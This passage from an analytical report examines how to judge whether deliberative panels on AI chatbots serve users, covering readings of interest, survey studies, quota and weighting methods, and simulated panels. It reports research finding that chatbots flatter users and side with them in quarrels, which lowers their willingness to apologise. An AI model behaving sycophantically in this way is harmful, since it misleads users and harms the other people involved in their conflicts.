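Non-users have interests too, since some will become users and others have stopped using the product. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Of the 439 who answered both times, 108 no longer used chatbots at all by the second survey. A survey of current users would miss these people, some of whom may have stopped because the product was bad for them. For a question about harm, the user group should include recent former users.

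### Three readings of interest

Even when the group is fixed, "in their interest" can mean at least three things, which will sometimes lead to different verdicts.

One reading of users' interest is **stated preference**, what people now say they want or choose. It works well for questions such as whether an AI agent should ask permission before it spends money. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, a survey of more than a thousand people, about eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower. Users know how much delay they can tolerate, and they probably aren't missing a fact that would change their minds. But people may not choose what they say they want. Someone who asks for confirmations in a survey might, after a week of them, approve every request without reading it.

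A person's **informed preference**, what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and arguments, can differ from their stated preference. Suppose a user describes her divorce to a chatbot and is happy with its default settings because she assumes the company will never use what she writes. If she learned that the company may train future models on her words, she would switch that setting off. Her satisfaction depends on a mistake, so it is a poor guide to her interest. The mistake is common, at least among children. In Common Sense Media's survey, 71% of them knew that chatbots might use what people tell them for training, and almost three in ten did not.

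Someone has to decide which facts are relevant, though, and using a product can change what people want, as can learning about it. A person may want an AI companion more after using one for a month than she did before, even if she was well informed both times.

The last reading is **wellbeing measured independently of preference**. The assessor measures loneliness, depression, sleep or time spent with friends, regardless of what the person thinks of the product. Suppose a man has read all the research on AI companions and still wants to talk to his every night, but his score on a loneliness scale gets steadily worse over a year. The product serves him if we judge by his informed preference, but if it is causing the decline, it probably doesn't serve him by this measure of wellbeing.

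Measured wellbeing has its own problems. Most scales are questionnaires, so they still depend on self-reports. Whoever picks the scale also decides what matters. People often accept lower wellbeing for the sake of something else, as parents of small children do.

The informed preferences that a deliberative poll is meant to produce are a natural standard for judging a panel of adults. But these preferences are the panel members' own, and even thorough briefing won't reveal how people fare after a year with a product.

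### Burke, the liberals and Pitkin

Pitkin found a similar disagreement in the history of political thought. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke treated interests, such as those of trade or farming, as broad, objective and belonging to no particular person. In his view, people could discover what was good for trade through inquiry and debate. A member of Parliament for Bristol, a trading city, could therefore look after the traders of Birmingham, which elected no members at the time. Burke called this virtual representation. In a 1774 speech to Bristol's voters, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that a representative owes them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

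Pitkin contrasts Burke with liberal writers, including the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who thought that interests belong to individuals and that each person is usually the best judge of their own. On this view, a representative has very little justification for overruling people for their own good.

Some interests in AI products look like the kind Burke described. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects has an interest in an accurate answer, and a panel could work out what follows from this without knowing any particular user's opinions. Whether the chatbot should be chatty or curt is closer to the liberal picture, since it depends on little beyond what each person likes. AI companions are difficult because they involve both kinds of interest, since users are the authorities on whether they enjoy the company but not on how it will affect their friendships.

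Burke's view does not allow adult members to serve as virtual representatives of minors, because it requires that some people who share the interest actually choose a representative. Birmingham's traders met this condition because traders in Bristol shared their interest and voted. Adults who use chatbots do not share the interests of a 14-year-old in this way, since those interests depend on being 14.

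Pitkin's own requirement, that representatives serve people's interest in a way that responds to them, falls between the two. Representatives need not follow people's wishes, but those wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant", and representatives should not be in serious and persistent conflict with the people they represent. An assessor can test for such conflict when users dislike a panel's recommendation. The panel may understand their interest better than they do, but if they keep objecting after hearing the reasons, it becomes more likely that the panel misjudged it.

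### What people like and what it does to them

The differences between the three readings matter mainly because people do not reliably like what is good for them. Several recent experiments measured both what people liked and what benefited them, and in most of them the two differed.

The clearest results concern sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people and agree with them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a web forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum's readers had ruled against every one of these posters, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

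The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again.

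The other party to the quarrel is a bystander, and loses most directly from sycophantic advice. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those given non-sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its effect. This is some evidence against relying on disclosure, though nobody told them that the reply was flattery, which an informed user would most want to know.

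The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. Each participant also had only one conversation.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed the last of these limits in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They ran five studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week study whose sample matched the American census. By the end of that study, people were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to the sycophantic AI as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. When offered a choice of response styles, a majority still chose the sycophantic one because it made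 them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

Given that result, a census-matched panel that tried the response styles and then voted on them might well choose the sycophantic one. It would then report users' preferences accurately but recommend a style that makes their friendships less satisfying.

The evidence on companionship is more mixed. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To control how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, the researchers added a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. They scaled the vector by a multiplier that ranged from −1, which made the model colder and more formal, to +1, which made it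 warmer and more personal. The warm versions used humour, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings.

On 100-point scales, people found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. The advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while attachment grew. People who had talked to a relationship-seeking version felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They were also nearly 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future.

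Their wellbeing hardly changed. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into one score for emotional health. The difference between people who had used the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and connection to others, was 0.04, also indistinguishable from zero. So the trial gives little reason to think that warmth harmed the average person within a month. It also shows that people can like a product more and grow more attached to it without being any better off.

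Averages may hide a minority who fare worse. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. The warm versions of the AI produced about one extra case of this for every 23 people, and one for every 11 when participants also talked about emotional matters, as companion users presumably do.

A month may be too short for effects on wellbeing to appear. *Living with AI Companions*, which used two surveys about a year apart, links sustained companionship to lower wellbeing, and connects this to less contact with other people. Only 37% of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected statistically for dropout. Nobody assigned the users to have a companion, so the link may also arise because lonely people seek companions out. The study is weaker evidence of cause than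 the British trial, but its participants are much more like real companion users.

### The charge of paternalism

If users' preferences can mislead, someone could use that as a reason to ignore them. Adults choose wine, motorbikes and bad boyfriends, and on most liberal views nobody is entitled to stop them for their own good. A panel of strangers that restricts companions because it knows better than the people who use them looks like an especially bad case, since many of those strangers give up nothing themselves. Ordinary people seem to share the worry. In a later survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, only 8.4% wanted another person to make community decisions on their behalf. About half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided. (Two-thirds of the sample were under 35, and the question was about local decisions,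 not AI products.)

The charge has some force, but there are good replies to it. The company has to give its chatbot some default personality, and any default will influence users. If it trains the model on ratings that people give right after a conversation, it has already favoured their momentary reactions over what they would want on reflection. Asking whether a different default would be better for users doesn't take away any freedom they had before, particularly if they can change the setting.

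A rule that protects bystanders isn't paternalistic, because it restricts one person for another's sake. The charge of paternalism is weaker when the users are children. Evidence about wellbeing doesn't have to override anyone's choice, because a company can tell users what the research found and let them decide. Measured wellbeing then becomes part of what informs their preferences.

How much these replies justify depends heavily on the size of the effect. The British trial suggests that if a company moved 1,000 people from warm versions to cold ones, about 43 fewer would show signs of dependency. The others would mostly lose something they liked, with no measurable gain in wellbeing. That seems a reasonable case for a warning or a milder default, but a weak one for a ban. Pitkin thinks representatives owe people an explanation when they override their wishes. Here, that explanation should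 include numbers that could persuade adult users.

### Fixing both choices before reading the results

Suppose a panel recommends that chatbots be less warm by default. Users say they prefer the warm versions, so the panel has failed them if the standard is stated preference. If the standard is wellbeing measured over a month, the recommendation makes no difference to the average user, though it may protect a minority from dependency. An assessor who already has a view of the panel could choose whichever standard supports it.

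There is plenty to pick from. Four possible user groups (all adult users, daily users, companion users and minors) and three readings of interest make 12 combinations. Imagine a recommendation that has nothing to do with users' interests, but has a one-in-five chance of appearing to fit each combination. If the chances were independent, the probability that it would appear to fit at least one is

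$$1 - 0.8^{12} \approx 0.93.$$

The combinations overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still be well above one in five.

The remedy is to define the user group and what counts as its interest before looking at the panel's results, just as the experimenters above registered their analyses in advance. For a forum on AI companions, the assessor might define users as adults who have talked to a companion at least weekly in the past year, including those who have since stopped. The assessor might use informed preference as the main standard and loneliness after six months as a check. Minors would get a separate verdict based on their wellbeing and reported wishes, and bystanders would get another. If the assessor later finds a good reason to change the definitions, the report should give the verdict under both the old and the new ones.

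## Checking whom a panel resembles

After deciding who the users are, an assessor compares the panel with them. Organisers usually publish a narrower comparison, a table showing that the panel matches the census on a few traits. The strength of this evidence depends on how they produced the match and which traits they left out.

### Quotas and selection algorithms

Organisers of citizens' assemblies match a panel to the population by setting quotas, which are lower and upper limits on how many members may have each trait. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a panel of 100 for Wisconsin, where 42% of voters are Democrats, 42% Republicans and 16% undecided. The quotas might require 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, and also 30 to 36 people with a college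 degree.

The organiser first invites thousands of people at random. Those who accept form a pool, and software draws the panel from the pool at random within the quotas. The pool rarely resembles the population, partly because graduates accept more often than other people. Suppose a pool of 1,000 volunteers contains 700 graduates, in a country where 35% of adults have a degree. A matched panel of 40 needs 14 graduates and 26 non-graduates. Each graduate in the pool has a 14/700 = 2% chance of a seat, and each non-graduate has a 26/300 = 8.7% chance.

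With quotas on many traits at once, some volunteers' chances of selection can fall close to zero. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) applied an older, widely used selection method to data from ten real assemblies and found that this happened in nine. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, builds a collection of panels that all meet the quotas and gives each panel a probability of selection. It sets those probabilities to make the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The older method gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6%.

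This makes selection fairer and stops the software from excluding people with unusual combinations of traits. But it equalises chances only among volunteers. Someone who threw the invitation away has no chance of being selected, and no algorithm can determine what she would have said.

Quotas on single traits also leave the combinations uncontrolled. A panel of 40 could meet quotas of half women and half over-50s with 20 older women and 20 younger men, leaving out younger women and older men entirely. An organiser could set a quota for each combination, but *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) points out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of traits, and the panel soon has too few seats to cover them.

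A panel that matches the population when it is selected may also no longer match it by the first session, because assemblies often select members months in advance and some never turn up. Across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, Assos and colleagues found higher dropout among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities and people with the least education or less permanent housing. An assessor should therefore ask for the traits of the people who attended.

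### Weighting the answers

Company-backed deliberative polls rely more on raking, which reweights members' answers instead of changing who sits on the panel. The table shows three steps of raking for an invented panel of 100 people in a country where 51% of adults are women and 40% have a degree.

| | Members | After matching sex | After matching education | After matching sex again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
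| Women with a degree | 30 | 34.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Women without a degree | 15 | 17.0 | 29.3 | 29.8 |
| Men with a degree | 35 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 |
| Men without a degree | 20 | 17.8 | 30.7 | 30.2 |

Matching education lowers the share of women from 51% to 50.2%, and the third step brings both totals to within 0.1 percentage points of the census.

The 15 women without a degree now count about twice each, and the men with a degree count about half. The weighted panel is only as precise as an unweighted one of about 77 people. A more serious problem is that those 15 women have to represent all women without a degree. If women who sign up for a weekend of talk about chatbots are unusually keen on technology, raking will double the influence of their enthusiasm, and the panel will still match its demographic targets exactly.

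### Recruitment for the 2023 forum

For its 2023 forum, Meta chose four countries that Chang and colleagues describe as having large numbers of Meta users. YouGov then sampled each country's general adult population, whether or not people used Meta's products, so user numbers affected the choice of countries but not who was invited within them.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
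|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested in taking part | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Took part, as a share of those interviewed | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

Participants selected themselves by joining YouGov's survey panel, by saying they were interested in the discussions (about a third did), and by giving up a weekend (39% of those invited did). YouGov then raked the results by age, sex and education, and in the United States also by race. This would not correct for differences in curiosity about AI, spare time or confidence in speaking to strangers.

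Chang and colleagues recognise that a demographic match is not enough, and they also check attitudinal match, meaning whether the panel began with the same opinions as the people it represents. They compare the panel's first ratings with those of the control group, but both groups came from the same 5,476 people who had said they were interested. The comparison can therefore detect differences between interested people who attended and those whom YouGov did not invite, but not differences between either group and the 10,868 people who were not interested.

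Suppose that 60% of interested people support a proposal and only 40% of everyone else does. If a third of people are interested, support in the whole population is about 47%. The panel and the control group would both start at about 60%, so the check would show an excellent match even though both were 13 points too high. To find the error, the researchers would have to ask the same questions of people who turned down the forum. A few hundred of them would be enough, and YouGov had already interviewed more than ten thousand.

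The check gave mixed results. The panel and control group differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals in Germany, three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two such differences in each country, so only the German result clearly needs an explanation. The largest gap there was on letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, which the control group rated 4.8 out of 10 and the panel 3.8. German panel members also began more opposed than the control group to chatbots that draw on users' online activity.

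Chang and colleagues reply that the differences are small and that both German groups were on the same side of the scale each time. That is fair if the company only wants to know which way people lean, but a gap of one point is as large as most of the changes the researchers attribute to deliberation. The American result also looks better than it is. The panel was at least half a point below the control group on five proposals, but none of these gaps was statistically significant, partly because the control group had only about 240 people. The two groups were also not always close on the matched traits. In Brazil, 42% of the panel had secondary schooling as their highest level of education, compared with 54% of the control group.

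The mismatch in experience with AI is much larger. Before the event, 59.5% of the American members had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while Pew's figure that year for ChatGPT alone was 18% of American adults. The words "or a similar chatbot" must explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

American users and non-users were initially 20 to 30 points apart on whether people should be free to use chatbots however they like. If the true share of users was near 18%, the panel's share was about 41 points too high. With a gap of 25 points between the groups, that alone would have raised the panel's initial support by about 10 points. A company that wants to hear from users may even welcome the error, since it made the panel more like them. But nobody had planned it, and matching the panel on age, sex and education did not reveal it.

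### Which likenesses people care about

Organisers choose the traits for their quotas mostly by convention and from what the census records. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked the public instead. In two British surveys, respondents saw pairs of invented candidates for a citizens' assembly and chose the one who would represent them better. The candidates were described by gender, age group, ethnicity, education level, region, type of area and disability status.

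In the first survey, 1,151 respondents each judged ten pairs of candidates. Five pairs were for an assembly on general issues, and those profiles also showed which party each candidate supported. The other five were for an assembly on climate change, and those profiles showed how concerned each candidate was about the climate instead of their party. In the second survey, 576 other people each judged ten pairs for a climate assembly, with profiles that showed both party and climate concern.

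For each trait, a candidate had a 50% chance of matching the respondent. The researchers could then compare how often a respondent chose candidates who differed from them on a trait with how often they chose candidates who shared it. Averaged over respondents, the penalty for a mismatch on trait $a$ is

$$\hat\tau_a = \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_i \left[\bar Y_i(\text{differs on } a) - \bar Y_i(\text{same on } a)\right],$$

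where $\bar Y_i$ is the share of such candidates that respondent $i$ chose and $N_a$ is the number of respondents who saw both kinds. A penalty of −0.10 means that people chose candidates who differed from them on that trait 10 percentage points less often.

Party had the largest penalty for the general assembly. For the climate assembly, climate concern had the largest penalty when the profiles left party out, and the second largest, after party, when they showed both. In each case, these traits had larger penalties than any demographic trait. Age and region generally came next, while disability and type of area mattered little. Age mattered most to respondents under 30, whose penalty for the general assembly was −0.21, about twice that of respondents over 60.

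A simple model using the seven demographic traits correctly predicted 60% of people's choices in the second survey, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding party raised this to 65.5%, and adding concern as well raised it to 69%. Demographic likeness matters, but much of what people want from a representative depends on other things.

Respondents also cared about things other than likeness. Fairly concerned respondents did not mind candidates who were more concerned than they were, but very concerned respondents strongly disliked candidates who were less concerned. In the second survey, the most common suggestions for what else would help, from 27 people, were about how a member deliberates, such as listening and being open-minded. One respondent to the first survey wrote that "how and why they think and decide is relevant," which is consistent with Pitkin's view.

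The wording of the task probably affected these results. Respondents were asked who would better represent them as someone with a similar background, experiences and concerns, which encourages people to look for a match and give extra weight to climate concern. They also chose between lists of traits, without meeting anyone or hearing them argue.

### When quotas miss the trait that matters

The organiser might hope that quotas on age, education and party will balance climate concern indirectly, since these traits are related. Kalayci and colleagues tested this by treating the 1,151 respondents as a pool of volunteers and drawing 250 panels of 40 from it by each of four methods, using LEXIMIN wherever there were quotas. To measure how far each panel's mix of opinions was from the pool's, they used total variation distance:

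$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell}\left|s_\ell - p_\ell\right|.$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the share of the panel at level of concern $\ell$, and $p_\ell$ is the share of the pool at that level. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the panel and the pool have no level in common.

In this pool, 3.7% of people were not at all concerned about the climate, 14.9% were not very concerned, 43.5% were fairly concerned and 37.8% were very concerned. A panel of 40 might have 1, 4, 16 and 19 people at these levels, or 2.5%, 10%, 40% and 47.5%. The gaps between the panel and the pool are 1.2, 4.9, 3.5 and 9.7 points. They add up to 19.3 points, and half of that gives a distance of about 0.097. This is also the share of seats that would have to go to people with a different level of concern for the panel to match the pool perfectly, about four of the 40.

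| Selection method | Average distance | Equivalent in seats |
|---|---|---|
| Random, without quotas | 0.094 | 3.8 |
| Quotas on seven demographic traits | 0.095 | 3.8 |
| Quotas on demographic traits and party | 0.091 | 3.6 |
| Quotas on demographic traits, party and climate concern | 0.035 | 1.4 |

The demographic quotas did no better than a random draw. Party quotas barely helped, although party and climate concern are moderately related. Of the pool's 355 Labour supporters, 159 were very concerned, 158 were fairly concerned and 38 were less concerned than that, so a quota that secures about 12 seats for Labour supporters leaves their level of concern almost entirely to chance. Only a quota on concern itself made a large difference. This held when the researchers varied the size of the panel and the strictness of the quotas.

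Most of the error in a panel of 40 comes from chance. The average error of a random draw shrinks roughly with the square root of the panel's size, so a random panel of 400 from the same pool would be at a distance of about 0.03 from the pool without any quotas. Deliberative polls the size of Meta's would therefore need quotas on opinion much less than assemblies do if the pool were representative of the public. Kalayci and colleagues measured their panels against the pool, not the British public, so their experiment leaves out the bias that arises when people decide whether to volunteer, which a larger panel does not reduce.

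### Quotas for an AI panel

For a panel on AI, the counterparts of climate concern would be how people use the product, how much they rely on it and how far they trust AI. The 2023 forum suggests that balancing a panel by age, sex and education does not reliably balance even how its members use the product. Use, reliance and trust differ a good deal in how easily an organiser could set quotas for them.

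Chatbot use is the easiest trait to check. People can report how often they use a chatbot and what for, and large surveys provide targets for the panel to match. If a company wants advice on behalf of its users, the targets should come from those users, not all adults.

Reliance is harder to define and much more expensive to recruit for. Suppose that an organiser wants the 4% of American adults who use chatbots for companionship to fill 80 of 400 seats, so that most small groups include at least one. If they take part at the 2023 forum's overall rate, the number of interviews needed is about

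$$\frac{80}{0.04 \times 0.095} \approx 21{,}000,$$

which is five times as many as YouGov held in the United States in 2023. Recruiting through the company's own list of users would cost far less, but the sponsor would then control who could be invited to judge its product. It would also be asking people to reveal something that many regard as private.

Trust in AI raises a different difficulty, because it is closely related to the opinions the panel is meant to form. Whoever sets the quota decides how many sceptics the panel includes. *Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) notes that organisers' choices of traits and categories are sometimes controversial and leave room for manipulation. A sponsor could count everyone who is not actively hostile to AI as "neutral" and fill the neutral seats with enthusiasts. The safeguard is to take both the question and the target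 from an independent survey and publish them before recruitment starts.

Each extra quota also makes the panel harder to draw. The seven demographic traits in the British study already allow nearly 39,000 combinations, and adding three levels each of use, reliance and trust would multiply that by 27. No panel can cover so many, and each new quota makes volunteers' chances of selection more unequal or leaves the software with no panel that meets them all. It seems better to drop some traits than to keep adding them. On a question about AI companions, region could probably be dropped before reliance.

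A cheaper option for large polls is to ask about use, reliance and trust in the baseline survey and add the answers to the raking. This works only if enough people of each kind take part. If three companion users are weighted to count as 16, their group's results still depend on three people and any oddities they have.

None of this would show that a better-matched panel serves users. The respondents in the British study said who they felt would represent them, and Kalayci and colleagues state clearly that predicting such choices does not measure anyone's welfare. People's choices can easily conflict with their welfare. For example, a man who trusts his chatbot too much may well feel best represented by someone who trusts hers just as much, and together they could recommend removing a warning they both need.

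### Simulated panels

A panel would not need people if it only had to resemble users. A language model can cheaply answer as a 34-year-old nurse from Ohio and ten thousand other characters in census proportions. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) has already used a simulated panel in AI policy, to simulate how adults with different skills would evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. A simulated panel can stand for users, at least in principle, but its members have no stake in the outcome, so a company's ban on chatbot romance wouldn't take a companion away from any of them.

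The likeness is also weaker than it looks, especially when the model has only demographic traits to go on. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,052 American adults whose answers a model tried to predict. In the latest version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the model was right 60.4% of the time when it had only a demographic profile, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the sample's most common answer. Adding a two-hour interview and the person's other survey answers raised accuracy to 72.8%, not far below the 79.5% of answers that people themselves repeated two weeks later.

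These figures are also a reason for caution about panels of real people. If a leading model gains only about one point of accuracy from a person's demographic profile, the profile probably contains little information about that person's opinions. Matching a panel on demographic traits may then do little to match it on opinions.

Simulations do better at predicting totals than individuals. The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), which describes a system trained on survey data. When two groups differed in opinion, the system got the direction of the difference right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographic traits. On opinion surveys, the total variation distance between its answers and real ones was about 0.06. That could be useful for making a rough forecast of a survey result.

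Without such training, the results can be much worse. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from national surveys. On average, the simulated groups' answers were 29 points away from those of the real groups. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the simulation matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, no better than chance. Adding a detailed life story to each simulated person's demographic traits did not help. The simulated people had to choose between two positions, which may have exaggerated the gaps, but the mismatch remained with the original questionnaires.

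Several other studies from 2026 report similar results. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that models come close to the average human answer but rarely reproduce which groups differ from which, and that they make simulated people too alike. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), the best of the models trained on survey data kept only half the spread of real people's answers. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which the answers of people's "digital twins" varied less than the people's own on 154 of 164 measures. Jang and colleagues also found less variation within demographic groups. On the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose an identical pair of answers almost half the time, compared with 4% to 8% of the time for two real people.

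A simulated panel can get every total right and still contain the wrong people. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared each real respondent to two American surveys with the simulated respondent whose answers to 100 questions were most similar. A score of 1 meant that a simulation came as close to the real respondents as another human sample would, and a higher score meant that it left some of them further from any counterpart. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A crude program that drew each answer separately from the real totals did better in the main tests, scoring 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other, though it had the advantage of using the human answers it was meant to match. The models miss respondents with unusual combinations of views, and a panel on AI companions may need such people most.

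Simulated discussion can also make characters seem to persuade each other when they mostly don't. When Jang and colleagues had characters debate in groups of six, between 35% and 50% changed sides, and the transcripts looked like respectful argument. The researchers then ran the same groups again without letting the characters see what the others had written. In five of the six models tested, the groups ended up in nearly the same place on average, so most of the change did not depend on the other characters' arguments.

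The debates produced a good range of reasons on both sides, and Jang and colleagues suggest using simulations for that purpose. An organiser could have a model draft the arguments for a briefing, then ask people who rely on the product what the draft missed.

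## Comparing a panel's recommendations with users' informed preferences

A panel can resemble users and still make recommendations that differ from users' informed preferences. To check whether the two match, an assessor has to separate users' answers from everyone else's.

Take an illustrative panel on which 60% of members use chatbots. After deliberating, 55% of the users and 30% of the non-users favour a rule. Total support is

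$$0.60 \times 55\% + 0.40 \times 30\% = 45\%.$$

The panel has rejected a rule that most of its users want. At these levels of support, the panel's majority would agree with the users' majority only if users filled more than 80% of the seats.

A bigger panel makes this error more likely. If the organiser draws members at random from a population with the same mix, a panel of 40 will show a majority against the rule about 74% of the time, and a panel of 500 about 99% of the time. If the organiser instead draws only from users, 55% of whom are in favour, the chance of a wrong majority is about 26% with 40 members and about 1% with 500, by the normal approximation. In this example, 40 users are a much better guide to users' views than 500 members of the public.

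The 45% is no error if the aim is to learn what the public thinks, but it is wrong as a verdict from users.

### What random selection guarantees

There is a mathematical literature on how close a panel's decision comes to the one the whole population would make. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, place people and alternatives at points in a space, so that the distance $d(i,c)$ measures how much person $i$ dislikes alternative $c$. The social cost $\mathrm{SC}(c)$ of an alternative is its total distance from everyone. A panel $P$ picks the alternative $c(P)$ with the lowest total distance from its own members, and the distortion of a selection method is

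$$\sup_d \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{SC}(c(P))\right]}{\min_c \mathrm{SC}(c)},$$

the worst ratio, over all possible arrangements of people and alternatives, between the expected cost of the panel's choice and the lowest possible cost. A distortion of 1 is perfect.

If each of $n$ people has the same chance of a seat on a panel of $k$, the distortion is at most $3 - 2k/n$, however many alternatives there are. A method that involves no chance can do almost as badly as 5 when the panel is small. The bound improves a good deal when the number of alternatives, $m$, is limited. A purely random panel then needs a size of the order of

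$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{m}{\varepsilon}$$

to keep the distortion below $1+\varepsilon$. The size of the population does not appear in this formula. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, going from 2 alternatives to 38 roughly doubles the panel required, while halving $\varepsilon$ more than quadruples it.

The users-only panel above shows what distortion measures. Suppose each user is at distance 0 from the outcome they want and 1 from the other. For every 100 users, the total distance is 45 if the rule is adopted and 55 if it is rejected, so the wrong decision gives a total 22% higher than the right one. A panel of 40 makes that mistake 26% of the time, for an expected excess of about 6%. With 500 members, the expected excess is about 0.3%. Mistakes on close questions raise distortion only slightly, because the two outcomes have similar total distances.

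Random selection can produce good panels on average and still occasionally produce a terrible one. Caragiannis and colleagues show that with an algorithm called Fair Greedy Capture, which gives every large enough cluster of similar people its share of seats, even the worst panel that can be drawn is at most a constant factor worse than the best. In their tests on real data, the algorithm also did better than purely random selection.

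These results are reassuring about sample size, but they rest on assumptions that an AI panel does not meet:

- Everyone the organiser draws takes part. In the 2023 forum, under a tenth of the people YouGov interviewed did.
- The guarantee covers only the population from which the draw is made. A random panel of adults can have a distortion near 1 for adults and still choose wrongly for users almost every time, as the mixed panel of 500 did.
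- The panel knows how much each member minds each outcome. A count of supporters gives equal weight to a woman who would lose her companion and a neighbour who finds companions sad. If members only rank the alternatives and a good voting rule picks the winner, the bound that Caragiannis and colleagues give is $3+\varepsilon$ instead of $1+\varepsilon$.
- People's positions stay fixed. Deliberation is supposed to move them.

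Letting the distances represent what people would think after deliberating would avoid the last problem, but the mathematics would then hold only if deliberation changed panel members just as it would change everyone else. Whether it does is a large part of what an assessor wants to find out.

### Users and non-users in 2023

Between 59.5% and 64.2% of the members in each country at Meta's 2023 forum had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event. Chang and colleagues conclude that users and non-users generally had similar views, with non-users more cautious. That conclusion fits Brazil better than the United States.

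| Country | Where users were more favourable before deliberation | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Slightly, on humanlike chatbots, free use including romance, offensive answers and use of past conversations | Most gaps narrowed slightly as non-users became more favourable. The gap on offensive answers for informed users grew, because non-users withdrew support |
| Germany | On the same four subjects | Gaps narrowed slightly, most of all on free use and offensive answers, with both groups moving |
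| Spain | By about 15 points on humanlike chatbots, and slightly on other proposals | The gap on humanlike chatbots barely changed, the one on past conversations narrowed, and the one on offensive answers widened |
| United States | By 20 to 30 points on free use including romance and on help with human relationships, and by about 20 on humanlike chatbots | Gaps generally narrowed slightly, with both groups moving |

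The "points" here are probably points of average rating rather than percentages of people. Chang and colleagues report 59.9% for Brazilian men and 52.7% for Brazilian women on humanlike chatbots. These average out to the Brazilian panel's mean rating, 5.64 out of 10, and not to the 47.5% of members who favoured the idea. If the American figures work the same way, users rated free use 2 to 3 points higher than non-users on the 0 to 10 scale.

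This is enough to estimate what American users thought. The whole panel's average rating for letting informed users do as they like, including romance, was 4.40 before deliberation. If $u$ is the users' average and $g$ is the gap, then

$$0.595\,u + 0.405\,(u - g) = 4.40, \quad\text{so}\quad u = 4.40 + 0.405\,g.$$

A gap of 2 to 3 points puts users between 5.2 and 5.6, just above the midpoint of 5. So American users leaned slightly towards allowing chatbot romance while the panel leaned against it, much as in the invented example. (If the gaps were shares of people after all, support was 45% to 49% among users and 37% on the whole panel.)

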